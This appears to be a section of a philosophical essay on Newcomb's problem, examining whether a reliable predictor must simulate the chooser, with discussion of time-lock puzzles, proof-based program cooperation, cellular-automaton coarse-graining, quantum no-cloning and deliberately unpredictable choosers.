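A category predictor's accuracy within a category can't exceed the share of members who make the more common choice. In the two-category example, it must be wrong about at least 5 per cent of the people in category 1. To be right 99.99 per cent of the time overall, it would need categories in which only one person in 10,000 went against the majority of their own category. Recording more characteristics helps only if some of them distinguish the exceptions from the rest of their category.

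Neal accepts that this won't work for people whose thoughts about the boxes vary widely. If a chooser's decision depends on whether an old memory happens to surface, she might take one box if asked on Monday and both if asked on Tuesday, even though her age, education and brain volume would be the same. The predictor may be right about most people like her, but it can't tell whether the memory will surface.

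The intentional stance has a similar blind spot. Dennett describes an observer who usually predicts a woman called Ella very well but is wrong about whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Dennett counts this among the errors he allowed for. He grants that signs of such a mistake often appear just before the person acts, and that someone who examined her closely enough might have seen it coming earlier. But that closer examination would mean switching to the design or physical stance and studying details the observer had ignored as noise.

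## The view that a choice can be worked out without running the process

An observer who studied Ella closely enough might predict that she would order the lobster. Following her thoughts one by one is only one way to get from the details he observed to that prediction. For some processes, a predictor that knows exactly what the steps are can find the result without running most of them.

### Repeated squaring

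Suppose an agent starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping the remainder after dividing by 77. She will take one box if the last number is even and both if it is odd. She gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so she takes one box.

A predictor that knows that 77 is 7 × 11 has a quicker method. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. The predictor subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, 6 × 10, to get 60. By Euler's theorem, the 60th power of any number that shares no factor with 77 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77. The predictor can therefore subtract any multiple of 60 from the exponent without changing the remainder. Since 1,024 is 17 × 60 + 4, the answer is 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16.

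The predictor never writes down 25 or 9. It may write down 4 on its way to 16, as the agent did, but only because the numbers are so small. Their size also allows another shortcut, since the agent's sequence repeats every four steps and someone who noticed this could skip ahead without knowing the factors of 77.

With large numbers, the repetition typically takes far too long to be useful, but knowing the factors of the divisor helps much more. Suppose the agent squares a trillion times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two 300-digit primes. At a million squarings a second, this would take her eleven or twelve days. A predictor that knew the primes would need only about three thousand multiplications, which would take a few thousandths of a second at the same speed.

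Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, use this difference to encrypt a message so that nobody can read it until a certain amount of time has passed. Someone might want her diaries to stay sealed for fifty years, for example. She would make the puzzle like this:

1. Multiply two large random primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and compute φ(*n*) = (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).
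2. Multiply the number of seconds the puzzle should last by the number of squarings the solver's computer can do in a second. Call the result *t*.
3. Encrypt the diaries with an ordinary secret key.
4. Pick a random number *a*, square it *t* times modulo *n*, and add the result to the key to hide it. Because she knows φ(*n*), she can reduce the exponent 2<sup>*t*</sup> first and finish almost at once.
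5. Publish *n*, *a*, *t*, the hidden key and the encrypted diaries, and erase *p* and *q*.

Anyone who wants to read the diaries has to find the result of the *t* squarings, and Rivest and colleagues know of no faster way than to start with *a* and do them all. Computing φ(*n*) from *n* is provably as hard as factoring *n*, which would take much longer than the squaring if the primes are large enough. Extra computers hardly help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. A faster computer does help, so the sender can fix the number of squarings but not the exact date when the diaries can be read. Rivest has since congratulated the first people to solve one of these puzzles, LCS35, in a talk titled *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*.

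An agent could use such a puzzle to choose between the boxes, taking one box if the final number is even. If nobody has the factors of *n*, the predictor has no known shortcut and would have to do the same squarings as the agent, either on a faster machine or by starting earlier. This would be true even if the agent published *n*, *a* and *t*.

This is about the best example for the claim that prediction must retrace the process. But Rivest and colleagues say only that repeated squaring seems to be inherently sequential, and nobody has proved it. A predictor with enormous resources could also factor *n* and then use the quick method, and the steps of a factoring program don't correspond to the agent's squarings. So retracing takes the least computation of any known method, but it isn't the only possible one.

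The example also shows that how easy an agent is to predict can depend on something that plays no part in her decision. Two agents might do exactly the same squarings, though one made *n* herself and still remembers the primes, which she doesn't use, while the other found *n* in a book. A predictor that could read memories would find the first agent's choice almost immediately, but would have to do all the squarings for the second.

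A defender of the simulation argument can fairly object that repeated squaring has a special algebraic structure. Nobody has found anything similar in human deliberation, so the example gives no reason to think that there are shortcuts for predicting people. But the example does refute the general claim that a predictor who knows everything about a process must go through its steps. The defender now needs evidence that people are more like the puzzle with the erased factors.

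### Proving what a program will do

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) mentions that one can predict an artificial agent by inspecting its source code and reasoning about it, or by running a copy. The paper calls both methods "simulation" because its results apply to either, but the two can be very different.

Suppose a program picks a secret whole number *k*, computes *k*<sup>2</sup> + *k*, and takes one box if the result is even. Running a copy would require knowing *k*, and the multiplication would be slow if *k* had a billion digits. But *k*<sup>2</sup> + *k* equals *k*(*k* + 1), and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so the program will take one box whatever *k* is. A predictor that uses this fact needs less information about the agent than a simulator would.

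Proof is especially useful when agents try to predict each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once after reading each other's code, and consider this setup analogous to Newcomb's problem. A natural strategy is to run the other program and respond to what it does. But if both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program ever chooses a move.

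One way to avoid this is to compare the two programs' text. A program that Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. It never has to run the other program, but it is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that, with a program of this kind, adding a comment to one copy's code would make the other defect.

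Their FairBot is more flexible. It looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When FairBot plays against another FairBot, it might seem that they could just as well both defect, each because the other does. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev showed that they will in fact cooperate, using a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Löb's theorem applies to any statement *P* for which the axioms prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true". It guarantees that the axioms then prove *P* as well. Slepnev's argument goes like this:

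1. Let *P* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of *P*. So the axioms prove that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove *P*.
4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

A practical version of FairBot would search only proofs up to some maximum length. There are finitely many of these, so the search always ends. If two such FairBots face each other and the limit is high enough, a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs ensures that each will find a proof that the other cooperates. Mutual simulation has no such limit, because every run starts another one. Two FairBots can also cooperate if their programmers used different languages, or even somewhat different axioms.

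FairBot cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anybody, though it could gain by defecting against them. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also looks for a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This lets PrudentBot predict what the opponent would do in a game that never takes place, again without running the opponent.

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor can use a proof to predict the choice of an agent with far more computing power than it has. Suppose the agent knows the predictor's program and runs it to find out what is in the opaque box, but her code makes her take both boxes whatever she learns. If the predictor simulated her, it would have to simulate her simulation of it, and so on forever. Instead, it can prove from her code that she will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

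Simulation doesn't always run forever, though. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a program that cooperates without checking with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet and ε is 0.1, they run nine simulations on average before one cooperates without checking and the programs waiting on its result cooperate too. However, the program also cooperates a tenth of the time against an opponent that always defects.

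With three players, each program has two others to simulate. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the simulations multiply faster than they stop unless ε is at least one half. Cooper and colleagues prevent this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which keeps all the simulations to the same maximum depth.

They prefer simulation to proof partly because a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network, may be easy to run but difficult or impossible to prove anything about. A person's brain is also hard to interpret, which is a serious reason to doubt that Newcomb's predictor could rely on proofs about the person's neurons.

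Lloyd's diagonal argument shows that no method of either kind works for every program. Rice's theorem extends this to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs.

Barasz and colleagues give an example in which proof-based prediction fails. An agent might cooperate only if a certain system of axioms is consistent, which none of the systems they use can prove or disprove. They also describe a series of increasingly "slow-moving" versions of FairBot. Any program of FairBot's type that defects against an unconditional defector will fail to achieve cooperation with the slower versions, even though those are designed to reciprocate cooperation.

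These limits matter less for a chooser who always answers within a fixed time. One can then always prove what she will do by listing her state after each step until she chooses. But anyone who writes out that proof has simulated her. A defender of the simulation argument can therefore grant that a proof is sometimes shorter than the process, as it is for *k*<sup>2</sup> + *k*, but reply that for a complicated agent the shortest proof may be little more than a record of running her. I know of no theorem on how often this happens for agents like us.

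Someone who follows Slepnev's four steps on paper learns what FairBot will do without searching through any proofs. The defender might point out that two identical FairBots search the same proofs in the same order, so each goes through the same states as the other and is a structural simulation of it. But this happens because they are identical, and the prediction doesn't require it.

Reading the code may also leave uncertainty that running a copy wouldn't remove. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors using a random number generator. Learning only that the robot plays each move a third of the time doesn't help its opponent, Alice, but she can win every game if she knows what the generator will produce.

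### Leaving out small-scale detail

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, look for ways to predict cellular automata without tracking every cell. They group the cells into blocks and use a fixed rule to replace each block with a single coarse cell. They then search for a second automaton that describes exactly how the coarse cells change. With blocks of three cells, for example, running the original automaton for three steps and then replacing the blocks must always give the same result as replacing the blocks first and running the coarse automaton for one step.

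One of Israeli and Goldenfeld's examples is rule 146, which makes a cell 1 if it and its two neighbours were 001, 100 or 111. Its patterns look random. They divide the row into blocks of three and replace each block with a coarse cell, which is 1 only if all three cells are 1. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1.

This works because, under rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row one step earlier. An unbroken stretch of 1s therefore loses a cell from each end at every step, and no new stretch of three or more can form elsewhere.

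Suppose an agent runs the cellular automaton rule 146 for 3,000 steps and takes one box only if three particular neighbouring cells are all 1 at the end. The predictor can work out her choice from the first row. She will take one box if those three cells and the 3,000 cells on each side of them all start as 1, and otherwise she will take both. But if her choice depended on a single cell, knowing whether the first row contained such a stretch of ones wouldn't be enough.

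Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They failed with the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right swapped, 0 and 1 swapped, or both. Rule 30 is also one of Zwirn and Delahaye's candidates for an irreducible process. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether they had failed for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspect that they lacked computing power, and they argue that almost every automaton has a coarse description on a large enough scale.

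Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for descriptions that turn one elementary rule into another, using every block size up to seven. Their more efficient algorithm ran on a laptop. They estimate that trying every possibility for blocks of seven would have taken about 10<sup>27</sup> years. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 rules that earlier work had failed to coarse-grain, and they list whether those rules can be coarse-grained as an open question.

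The count of 240 out of 256 is weaker evidence that complex processes are predictable than it may seem, because some of these descriptions leave out almost everything. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so Israeli and Goldenfeld regard it as irreducible, in a looser sense than Zwirn and Delahaye's. The only elementary rule they could reduce it to is rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 after one step. This reduction works because rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010. If a coarse cell is 1 only when its block contains that pattern, all the coarse cells are 0 from the second row onwards. The predictor learns only that 01010 will not appear again.

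An irreducible process can have a predictable part. In one cellular automaton, each cell holds a letter, which changes according to rule 110, and a digit, which changes according to rule 128. The automaton as a whole is irreducible, but someone who cares only about the digits can easily predict them without tracking the letters. A person's mind might be like this to some extent. Her daydreams could be impossible to forecast without following them step by step, while her opinion about Newcomb's boxes stays the same.

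The example is rather artificial because the letters and digits never affect each other. But in rule 146, changing a few cells in the first row can alter the fine pattern over a wider and wider area for as long as the automaton runs. The coarse description is still exactly right, because none of these changes can make an unbroken stretch of 1s where there wouldn't have been one. So a detail can have large and lasting effects on a process without changing the answer the predictor has to give.

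Rule 184 models traffic. Each 1 is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise stays where it is. Israeli and Goldenfeld replace each pair of cells with one of three states, for no cars, one car or two, which correspond roughly to empty road, moving traffic and jams. A predictor can forecast where the jams will be without knowing the exact position of every car.

Goldenfeld concluded that computational irreducibility is "not the right way to measure complexity", according to a news item from the American Physical Society. Wolfram thought Israeli and Goldenfeld's paper was useful but not very surprising. He had already accepted that irreducible systems could have some "superficial" regularities, though Israeli and Goldenfeld complained that he never made clear where superficial regularity ends.

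A defender of the simulation argument could say that a coarse automaton is still a simulation, just a less detailed one. This seems right for the traffic example. A predictor that runs the three-state version goes through states that match the road's jams and empty stretches in order, so it is a structural simulation if those are the relevant states. The reply doesn't work for rule 146, where the predictor can answer the question by measuring one stretch of 1s in the first row. Even a predictor that runs a coarse simulation leaves out much of what it would need to be a conscious copy.

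A person's choice may also depend on details that a coarse description omits, such as a chance memory. Even if a suitable description exists, it may be hard to find. For blocks of four cells, there are 65,534 ways to turn each block into a 0 or a 1, ignoring the two that give every block the same value. For blocks of five, there are more than four billion. Nobody has a comparable list of ways to simplify a brain, or a method for picking the right one, though everyday concepts such as beliefs, desires and habits are rough candidates.

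### Theory and simulation in everyday prediction

Philosophers and psychologists have a related dispute about how people predict each other's actions from beliefs and desires. According to the *theory theory*, we apply a set of mostly unspoken generalizations, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. According to the *simulation theory*, which Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed in the 1980s, we use our own minds as a model. We imagine being in the other person's position, use our own decision-making to choose what to do there, and predict that she will do the same.

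Suppose you want to predict whether a friend will take both boxes. If you reason from a theory, you might recall that she accepts CDT and that people who accept it take both. If you simulate her, you might imagine being sure that the money either is or isn't already in the box, and notice that you feel inclined to take both.

Heal's case for simulation is most persuasive when the other person has to think something through. If you want to know what your friend will conclude from an argument, it is usually easier to think about the argument than about your friend. A theory that covered everything a sensible person might infer from any set of premises would be impossibly long. You don't need one because you can draw the inferences yourself.

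Opponents of the simulation theory point out that people often mispredict their own choices. For example, people who are given a mug tend to ask a higher price for it than they predicted before they had it. If they had predicted this by running their own decision-making, they should have got it right. Simulation theorists can reply that imagining you own a mug isn't quite the same as owning one, so the process ran on the wrong input.

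Even if Heal and Goldman are right about how people usually make predictions, it doesn't follow that every predictor must work this way. The simulation they describe is also nothing like a copy of the other person, since you use your own mind and only a few of her beliefs. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) refer readers to a 2017 survey of this literature by Luca Barlassina and Robert Gordon, but find it unclear how the dispute bears on their own question of whether an agent facing a predictor should be unsure if she is the real agent or part of the prediction.

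Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps an agent should identify with anything that is certain to act exactly as she does, which would keep that uncertainty without a literal simulation. Matching her output would then be enough, as it is for Aaronson. On this view, the program that computes *k*<sup>2</sup> + *k* would have to identify with a one-line proof that the result is even.

Goldman distinguishes two kinds of simulation. A weather computer simulates a storm by applying a theory of the atmosphere. Someone who predicts what a friend will do by imagining being in her situation relies on having a mind that works like hers, and may have no theory at all, much as you can find out how a cake will turn out by baking another from the same recipe.

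The objection is that applying a sufficiently detailed theory amounts to running a structural simulation. Suppose a predictor's theory of one woman has a term for each of her memories and moods, and a law for how each affects what she thinks next. To forecast her choice, the predictor starts with her present state and applies the laws repeatedly until they yield a choice. It is deducing the consequences of a theory, but the states it derives match hers in order, so it is also running a structural simulation of her.

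Whether a predictor with a theory of the agent must work through each step depends on the kinds of laws in the theory, not only on its detail. A predictor that knows the factors of 77 has a complete theory of the agent who squares 2 ten times. It could work out any number in her sequence, but it can also calculate the last one directly, because Euler's theorem connects her starting number to much later ones. If a theory of someone's mind has no laws connecting earlier states to much later ones, the predictor has to apply it one step at a time. Nobody has found such laws for everything that might occur to a person while she thinks about the boxes. But if she is a philosopher who has defended taking both boxes for twenty years, the predictor may need only the law that she will take both.

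## The view that no reliable predictor is possible

Some people think that human choices always contain an element as unpredictable as a coin toss, so Newcomb's predictor can't exist. A philosopher who has defended taking both boxes for twenty years could still toss a coin when she faces them, and a predictor couldn't work out from her articles, her habits or the wiring of her brain how it would land. An anonymous reader of Aaronson's blog post felt certain that even an exact copy of Aaronson would choose differently from him, because randomness is at the root of nature.

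If no reliable predictor is possible, the claim that every reliable predictor simulates the agent is vacuously true, because there are no reliable predictors to serve as counterexamples. An agent could not infer from this claim that she might be a simulation, since there would be no such predictor to run one.

Neal quotes two philosophers with similar doubts about the problem. Arif Ahmed calls it science-fictional even when the predictor is only 90 per cent accurate, and J. L. Mackie thought no conceivable situation meets all the conditions the story naturally suggests. Neal's category predictor is a good answer to anyone who thinks no predictor could beat chance by a useful margin, so these doubts are more plausible about very accurate predictors.

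Arguments that no reliable predictor is possible need support from outside Newcomb's problem. Wolfgang, who had questioned whether prediction requires emulation, asked in the same comments how we could learn anything about a collection of molecules from a pure thought experiment.

### A fair coin

Suppose the chooser takes one box if a fair coin lands heads and both if it lands tails, and the predictor can learn nothing that helps it forecast the toss. If the predictor forecasts one box with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* × 1/2 + (1 − *q*) × 1/2, which is 1/2 whatever *q* is. A better brain scan or a faster computer wouldn't help. If the coin is biased and lands heads with probability *p*, the predictor does best by always forecasting the more likely result, and its accuracy is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger.

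A powerful computer might be able to predict an ordinary coin toss, so the chooser could use a quantum event instead, such as whether a radioactive atom decays in the next minute. In his 2013 essay, Aaronson explains why physicists don't regard such events as the output of a hidden deterministic rule.

His main example is a game for two players who can't communicate. Each receives a random bit and answers with a bit. They win if their answers match, except that when both receive a 1, their answers must differ. No plan made in advance can win more than 75 per cent of the time, but players who measure a shared pair of entangled particles can win about 85 per cent of the time. If the particles already carried a fixed result for every possible measurement, they would be no better than a plan made in advance. Experiments since the 1980s have increasingly confirmed that entangled particles break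 limits of this kind. One can still believe that everything was settled beforehand, but only by supposing that the particles influence each other faster than light or that their properties are somehow coordinated with the experimenters' own choices.

A chooser can probably limit any predictor to 50 per cent accuracy by randomizing, but this doesn't make other people harder to predict. If one chooser in five tosses a quantum coin and the predictor is right about everyone else, its average accuracy is still 90 per cent, the same as for the letter-counters.

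A defender of the no-predictor view could say that brains randomize whether or not people want them to. This matters only if the randomness changes which boxes people take. If random events in a committed two-boxer's brain would make her take just one box in only 1 of 10,000 trials, a predictor that ignored those events would be right about her with probability 0.9999.

### Two rules for choosers who randomize

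Suppose the chooser takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor knows *p* but can't foresee the outcome. If it always forecasts the likelier choice, she can exploit it. In Neal's example, she sets *p* = 0.8, so she knows that the predictor forecast one box and that the million is there. Before she randomizes, the forecast has a 0.8 chance of being right. But she also knows that it will be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. Under EDT, she then has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

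She could also do better than a committed one-boxer by choosing *p* = 0.51. She would still get the million, and 49 per cent of the time she would get the extra $1,000, for an average of $1,000,490.

Nozick's rule removes this advantage by leaving the opaque box empty for anyone who randomizes. She then gets an average of $1,000 × (1 − *p*), which is less than she would get by definitely taking both boxes. The predictor only has to foresee that she will use a coin, not how it will land. Neal, who considers the rule unmotivated, notes that people commonly randomize in games. It is also unclear which choices the rule should cover. If random events in the brain affect everybody's choices a little, the predictor must either leave the opaque box empty for everyone or distinguish between relying on a random event and being influenced by one.

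Aaronson's predictor instead puts the million in the box with probability *p*, the same probability with which she takes one box. Since its randomizing is independent of hers, there are four possible outcomes:

| Opaque box | Her choice | Probability | She gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | One box | *p*<sup>2</sup> | $1,000,000 |
| Full | Both boxes | *p*(1 − *p*) | $1,001,000 |
| Empty | One box | (1 − *p*)*p* | $0 |
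| Empty | Both boxes | (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> | $1,000 |

Her expected payoff is therefore

1,000,000*p*<sup>2</sup> + 1,001,000*p*(1 − *p*) + 1,000(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

To simplify this, split the 1,001,000 into 1,000,000 and 1,000 and collect the terms:

1,000,000*p*[*p* + (1 − *p*)] + 1,000(1 − *p*)[*p* + (1 − *p*)] = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)

A fair coin earns her $500,500 on average, and each percentage point she adds to *p* adds $9,990. Under EDT, she should therefore set *p* to 1 and take one box. CDT still conflicts with EDT here, because it treats the contents of the box as already settled and so implies that she should set *p* to 0 and always get the extra $1,000.

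Neal accepts this but points out that the predictor's accuracy may be as low as 1/2. The forecast matches her choice with probability *p*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, which is 0.5 for a fair coin and 0.68 when *p* is 0.8. In the second case, the predictor would be right more often if it always forecast one box. It knows her probabilities exactly but doesn't reliably predict her choice.

A predictor could follow Aaronson's rule without calculating *p* by making an exact copy of the chooser, giving the copy its own coin, and filling the box if the copy takes one box. If the chooser decides by tossing a fair coin, this predictor would be wrong half the time too, so even an exact copy isn't enough to predict someone who randomizes. A copy isn't necessary for following the rule either, because a predictor that knows the chooser will toss a fair coin knows that *p* is 0.5.

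### Copying a brain

Aaronson mentioned another possible obstacle after a commenter's remark about quantum mechanics. The predictor needs to know the state of the chooser's brain, and it might not be able to learn this without violating the *no-cloning theorem*. According to this theorem, no physical procedure can take a system in an arbitrary unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state.

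The simplest case is a *qubit*, the quantum version of a bit. Its state is α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are numbers that determine how likely a measurement is to give 0 or 1. Measuring the qubit yields a single bit, and the rest of the information about α and β is lost. The proof that nobody can copy it, which Aaronson gives in his essay, is short:

1. Suppose a machine copies ordinary bits correctly, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩.
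2. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.
3. Two genuine copies would instead have the state α<sup>2</sup>|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β<sup>2</sup>|1⟩|1⟩.
4. These states are the same only if α or β is zero, in which case the qubit was just an ordinary bit.

For example, if α and β are equal, measurements of two genuine copies would disagree half the time, but measurements of the machine's two qubits would always agree.

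The theorem doesn't apply if you know how someone prepared the qubit, because you can then prepare another one in the same way. It also allows *quantum teleportation*, which exactly recreates an unknown state elsewhere but destroys the original. A predictor that teleported the chooser's entire quantum state into its laboratory would have a perfect model of her, but she would no longer be in the facility to choose a box.

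It is less clear whether this matters for predicting people. The particles in a laptop are quantum systems too, yet anyone can copy the laptop's files, because it stores them as ordinary bits. Aaronson thinks the evidence is overwhelming that the brain also computes and stores information classically on the scales that most interest neuroscientists. So the theorem is an obstacle only if events on much smaller scales can change a decision. His example is the sodium-ion channels that help determine whether a neuron fires. Neuroscientists model the channels' opening and closing as random, but Aaronson quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that nobody yet knows how much of the randomness in neurons comes from quantum events.

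Even if quantum events do affect our choices, Aaronson doesn't think ordinary quantum randomness is enough to defeat a predictor, since it could still calculate *p*. He is more interested in *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, which is uncertainty that nobody has a reliable way to express as a probability. His proposal, the *freebit picture*, goes like this:

1. No known law fixes the exact quantum state in which the universe began, and we may have no objective way to assign probabilities to the possibilities.
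2. Some qubits have come down to us from that state without leaving any large-scale record from which a predictor could work out their probabilities. Aaronson calls them *freebits*.
3. The no-cloning theorem prevents the predictor from learning a freebit's state by measuring the freebit itself.
4. Chaotic processes in the brain amplify the effects of some freebits until they influence a decision.

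A predictor facing such a chooser couldn't follow Aaronson's rule for filling the box, because it would have no *p* to use. The chooser would be unpredictable in a much deeper way than a coin toss is.

But nobody knows whether freebits exist. Aaronson considers light left over from the early universe, which constantly reaches the Earth, as a possible source. But this light dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and it isn't obvious how a freebit could have survived until then. He also wonders whether someone deep in a mine, shielded from this light, would become predictable. He is sceptical of the picture himself and says that discoveries in physics or neuroscience could refute it.

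Aaronson argues that only a law of physics, such as the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, could rule the predictor out for good, because future technology might overcome any merely practical difficulty in scanning brains. He is answering a commenter who thought the theorem was overkill because brains are already so hard to scan.

The theorem rules out perfect copies, but Newcomb's predictor may not need one. Neal doesn't see how a perfect predictor could exist in the real world, and he accepts that simulating someone's thoughts accurately may be beyond any possible technology. But he also considers a predictor that runs several somewhat unreliable simulations to improve its forecast. A close but imperfect simulation would presumably be right about people with settled opinions and wrong more often about people who are nearly undecided.

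How much the extra simulations help depends on where the errors come from. Suppose the chooser's decision is effectively settled, and each simulation independently has a 0.8 chance of matching it. The majority result of eleven simulations would then be right almost 99 per cent of the time. But if the results vary because she would take one box only 80 per cent of the time, running more simulations cannot raise the predictor's accuracy above 80 per cent.

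### Doing the opposite of the forecast

Some people might be unpredictable even if physics were deterministic and the predictor knew everything about them. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a chooser who cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option she gets. He calls such a person *contrapredictive*. Telling her the forecast would obviously ruin it, but Scriven argues that keeping it secret may not help:

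1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that she will choose option A, and that this is true.
2. She knows what information the predictor has, and has time to work out what it implies about her choice.
3. She therefore works out that the predictor expects her to choose A.
4. She wants to surprise the predictor, so she chooses something else.
5. This contradicts the first step, so the predictor's information must imply either a false forecast or none at all.

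The predictor might still guess correctly, but Scriven is concerned with forecasts the predictor has good reason to trust. He also thinks defying a forecast, when possible, is a better strategy than randomizing. A random choice among *n* options leaves the predictor a 1 in *n* chance of being right, whereas someone who knows the forecast can make sure it is wrong.

Scriven accepts that a third person could predict the agent, as long as she doesn't know what that person knows or doesn't mind that person predicting her. If she has only two options, she can't count on defeating more than one predictor at a time, because when two predictors disagree about whether she will take one box or both, one of them has to be right.

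Newcomb's chooser usually has a weaker reason to be contrapredictive. If she worked out that the forecast was one box, she could defy it by taking both and gain an extra $1,000. But if she worked out that the forecast was both boxes, she could defy it only by leaving with nothing, which she would do only if beating the predictor were worth more than $1,000 to her. A chooser who wanted only the money would take both boxes whichever forecast she discovered, so the predictor could safely forecast both boxes.

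Neal discusses a version in which both boxes are transparent, so the chooser learns the forecast by looking. Some people might take only one box if the million is missing and both if it is there, and no predictor can be right about them. Others might do the reverse, and the predictor will be right about them whatever it forecasts.

In the usual version, she also cannot know what the predictor found when it examined her. Scriven's second step would therefore be hard for her to carry out, even apart from the calculation involved.

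### Whether both sides can finish

David Lewis, who later wrote about replicas and the prisoner's dilemma, and Richardson raise the problem of the amount of calculation in their reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They point out that the predictor's failure is significant only if it had enough time and computing power to finish its forecast. For the forecast to fail, the defier must also be able to finish duplicating it. Scriven assumes that both can finish in the same contest, which Lewis and Richardson call the *Compatibility Premise*.

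They see no reason to accept it, because how much each side must calculate depends on how much the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that the predictor needs at least one more step than the defier takes, and the defier needs at least one more step than the predictor takes. If the defier can take 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001. But if it takes 1,001, the defier needs 1,002. No pair of numbers lets both finish, so the possible results are:

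| | Defier finishes | Defier doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor finishes** | Impossible in this example | The forecast is right |
| **Predictor doesn't finish** | The predictor has to guess, and the defier avoids its guess | Each has to guess |

Lewis and Richardson think the premise is easy to accept by mistake. For any defier, there could be a predictor with enough computing power to forecast her, and for any predictor, there could be a defier with enough to escape it. It doesn't follow that a predictor and a defier could each have enough against the other, just as every number has a larger one but no two numbers are each larger than the other.

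Scriven might respond by letting the defier calculate for as long as she needs before choosing. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true after all. If the premise is false, both must calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that anyone could do this even in principle.

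They haven't shown that every possible defier and predictor are incompatible in this way. But Scriven needs the premise to prove that some people are unpredictable in principle, and he gives no argument for it. Without it, his argument shows only that each predictor has some possible defier it can't predict. This is consistent with Lloyd's result about deciders with time limits, which also doesn't rule out a predictor with more computing power.

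Newcomb's predictor must finish its forecast and fill the box before the chooser deliberates. If the forecast took a powerful computer and all her brain measurements, she is unlikely to reproduce it with pencil and paper. Aaronson also doesn't think it helps much to argue that she could defy a forecast she heard in advance, because the predictor can seal its forecast in an envelope for her to open after she has chosen. If the forecast were always right, he thinks reading it afterwards would probably change her view of herself as much as hearing it beforehand.

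### When the agent can simulate the predictor

The agent may have the advantage if it is a powerful computer program that can run a much simpler predictor and find out what is in the opaque box. But if the agent will take both boxes whatever it finds, the predictor may be able to prove this and leave the opaque box empty. The agent then gets $1,000, whereas a weaker agent that couldn't run the predictor might have taken only the opaque box and found the million.

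The outcome can depend on how much the predictor and the agent can prove about each other. Suppose both work by searching for proofs. One uses the standard axioms of arithmetic and can search without a time limit. The other uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which prove that everything provable from the arithmetic axioms is true, but it can consider only proofs up to some large fixed length.

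If the agent is the one using set theory, it can find a short proof that it will take one box exactly when the predictor proves that it will. It can therefore prove that taking one box gets it the million, so it takes one box. The predictor has time to trace the agent's whole search, so it foresees this and fills the box.

If the agent and the predictor swap methods, the agent has time to trace the predictor's whole search and learn what it put in the box. The agent then takes both boxes because that pays $1,000 more. The predictor can prove in advance that the agent will do this, so it leaves the box empty.

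The forecast is right in both cases, even though the agent in the second has more computing power than the predictor. To make that predictor fail, the agent would have to defy the forecast even when this meant giving up $1,000. A still more powerful predictor might then be able to forecast the defiance.

### Simulating an opponent who randomizes

A prediction can also be useful when it gives only the probabilities of an agent's moves. Kovařík and colleagues study games in which Alice can pay to simulate a robot that Bob has programmed to play for him. *Pure-strategy simulation* shows her exactly what the robot will do, including what its random number generator will produce, while *mixed-strategy simulation* shows only how likely each move is.

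The difference disappears if Bob randomizes before he submits the robot. Suppose he picks at random among three robots, one that plays only rock, one only paper and one only scissors. Alice can then learn the move from either kind of simulation. Newcomb's chooser should likewise toss her coin after the examination, because a predictor that could read her memories would know the result of a toss made the night before.

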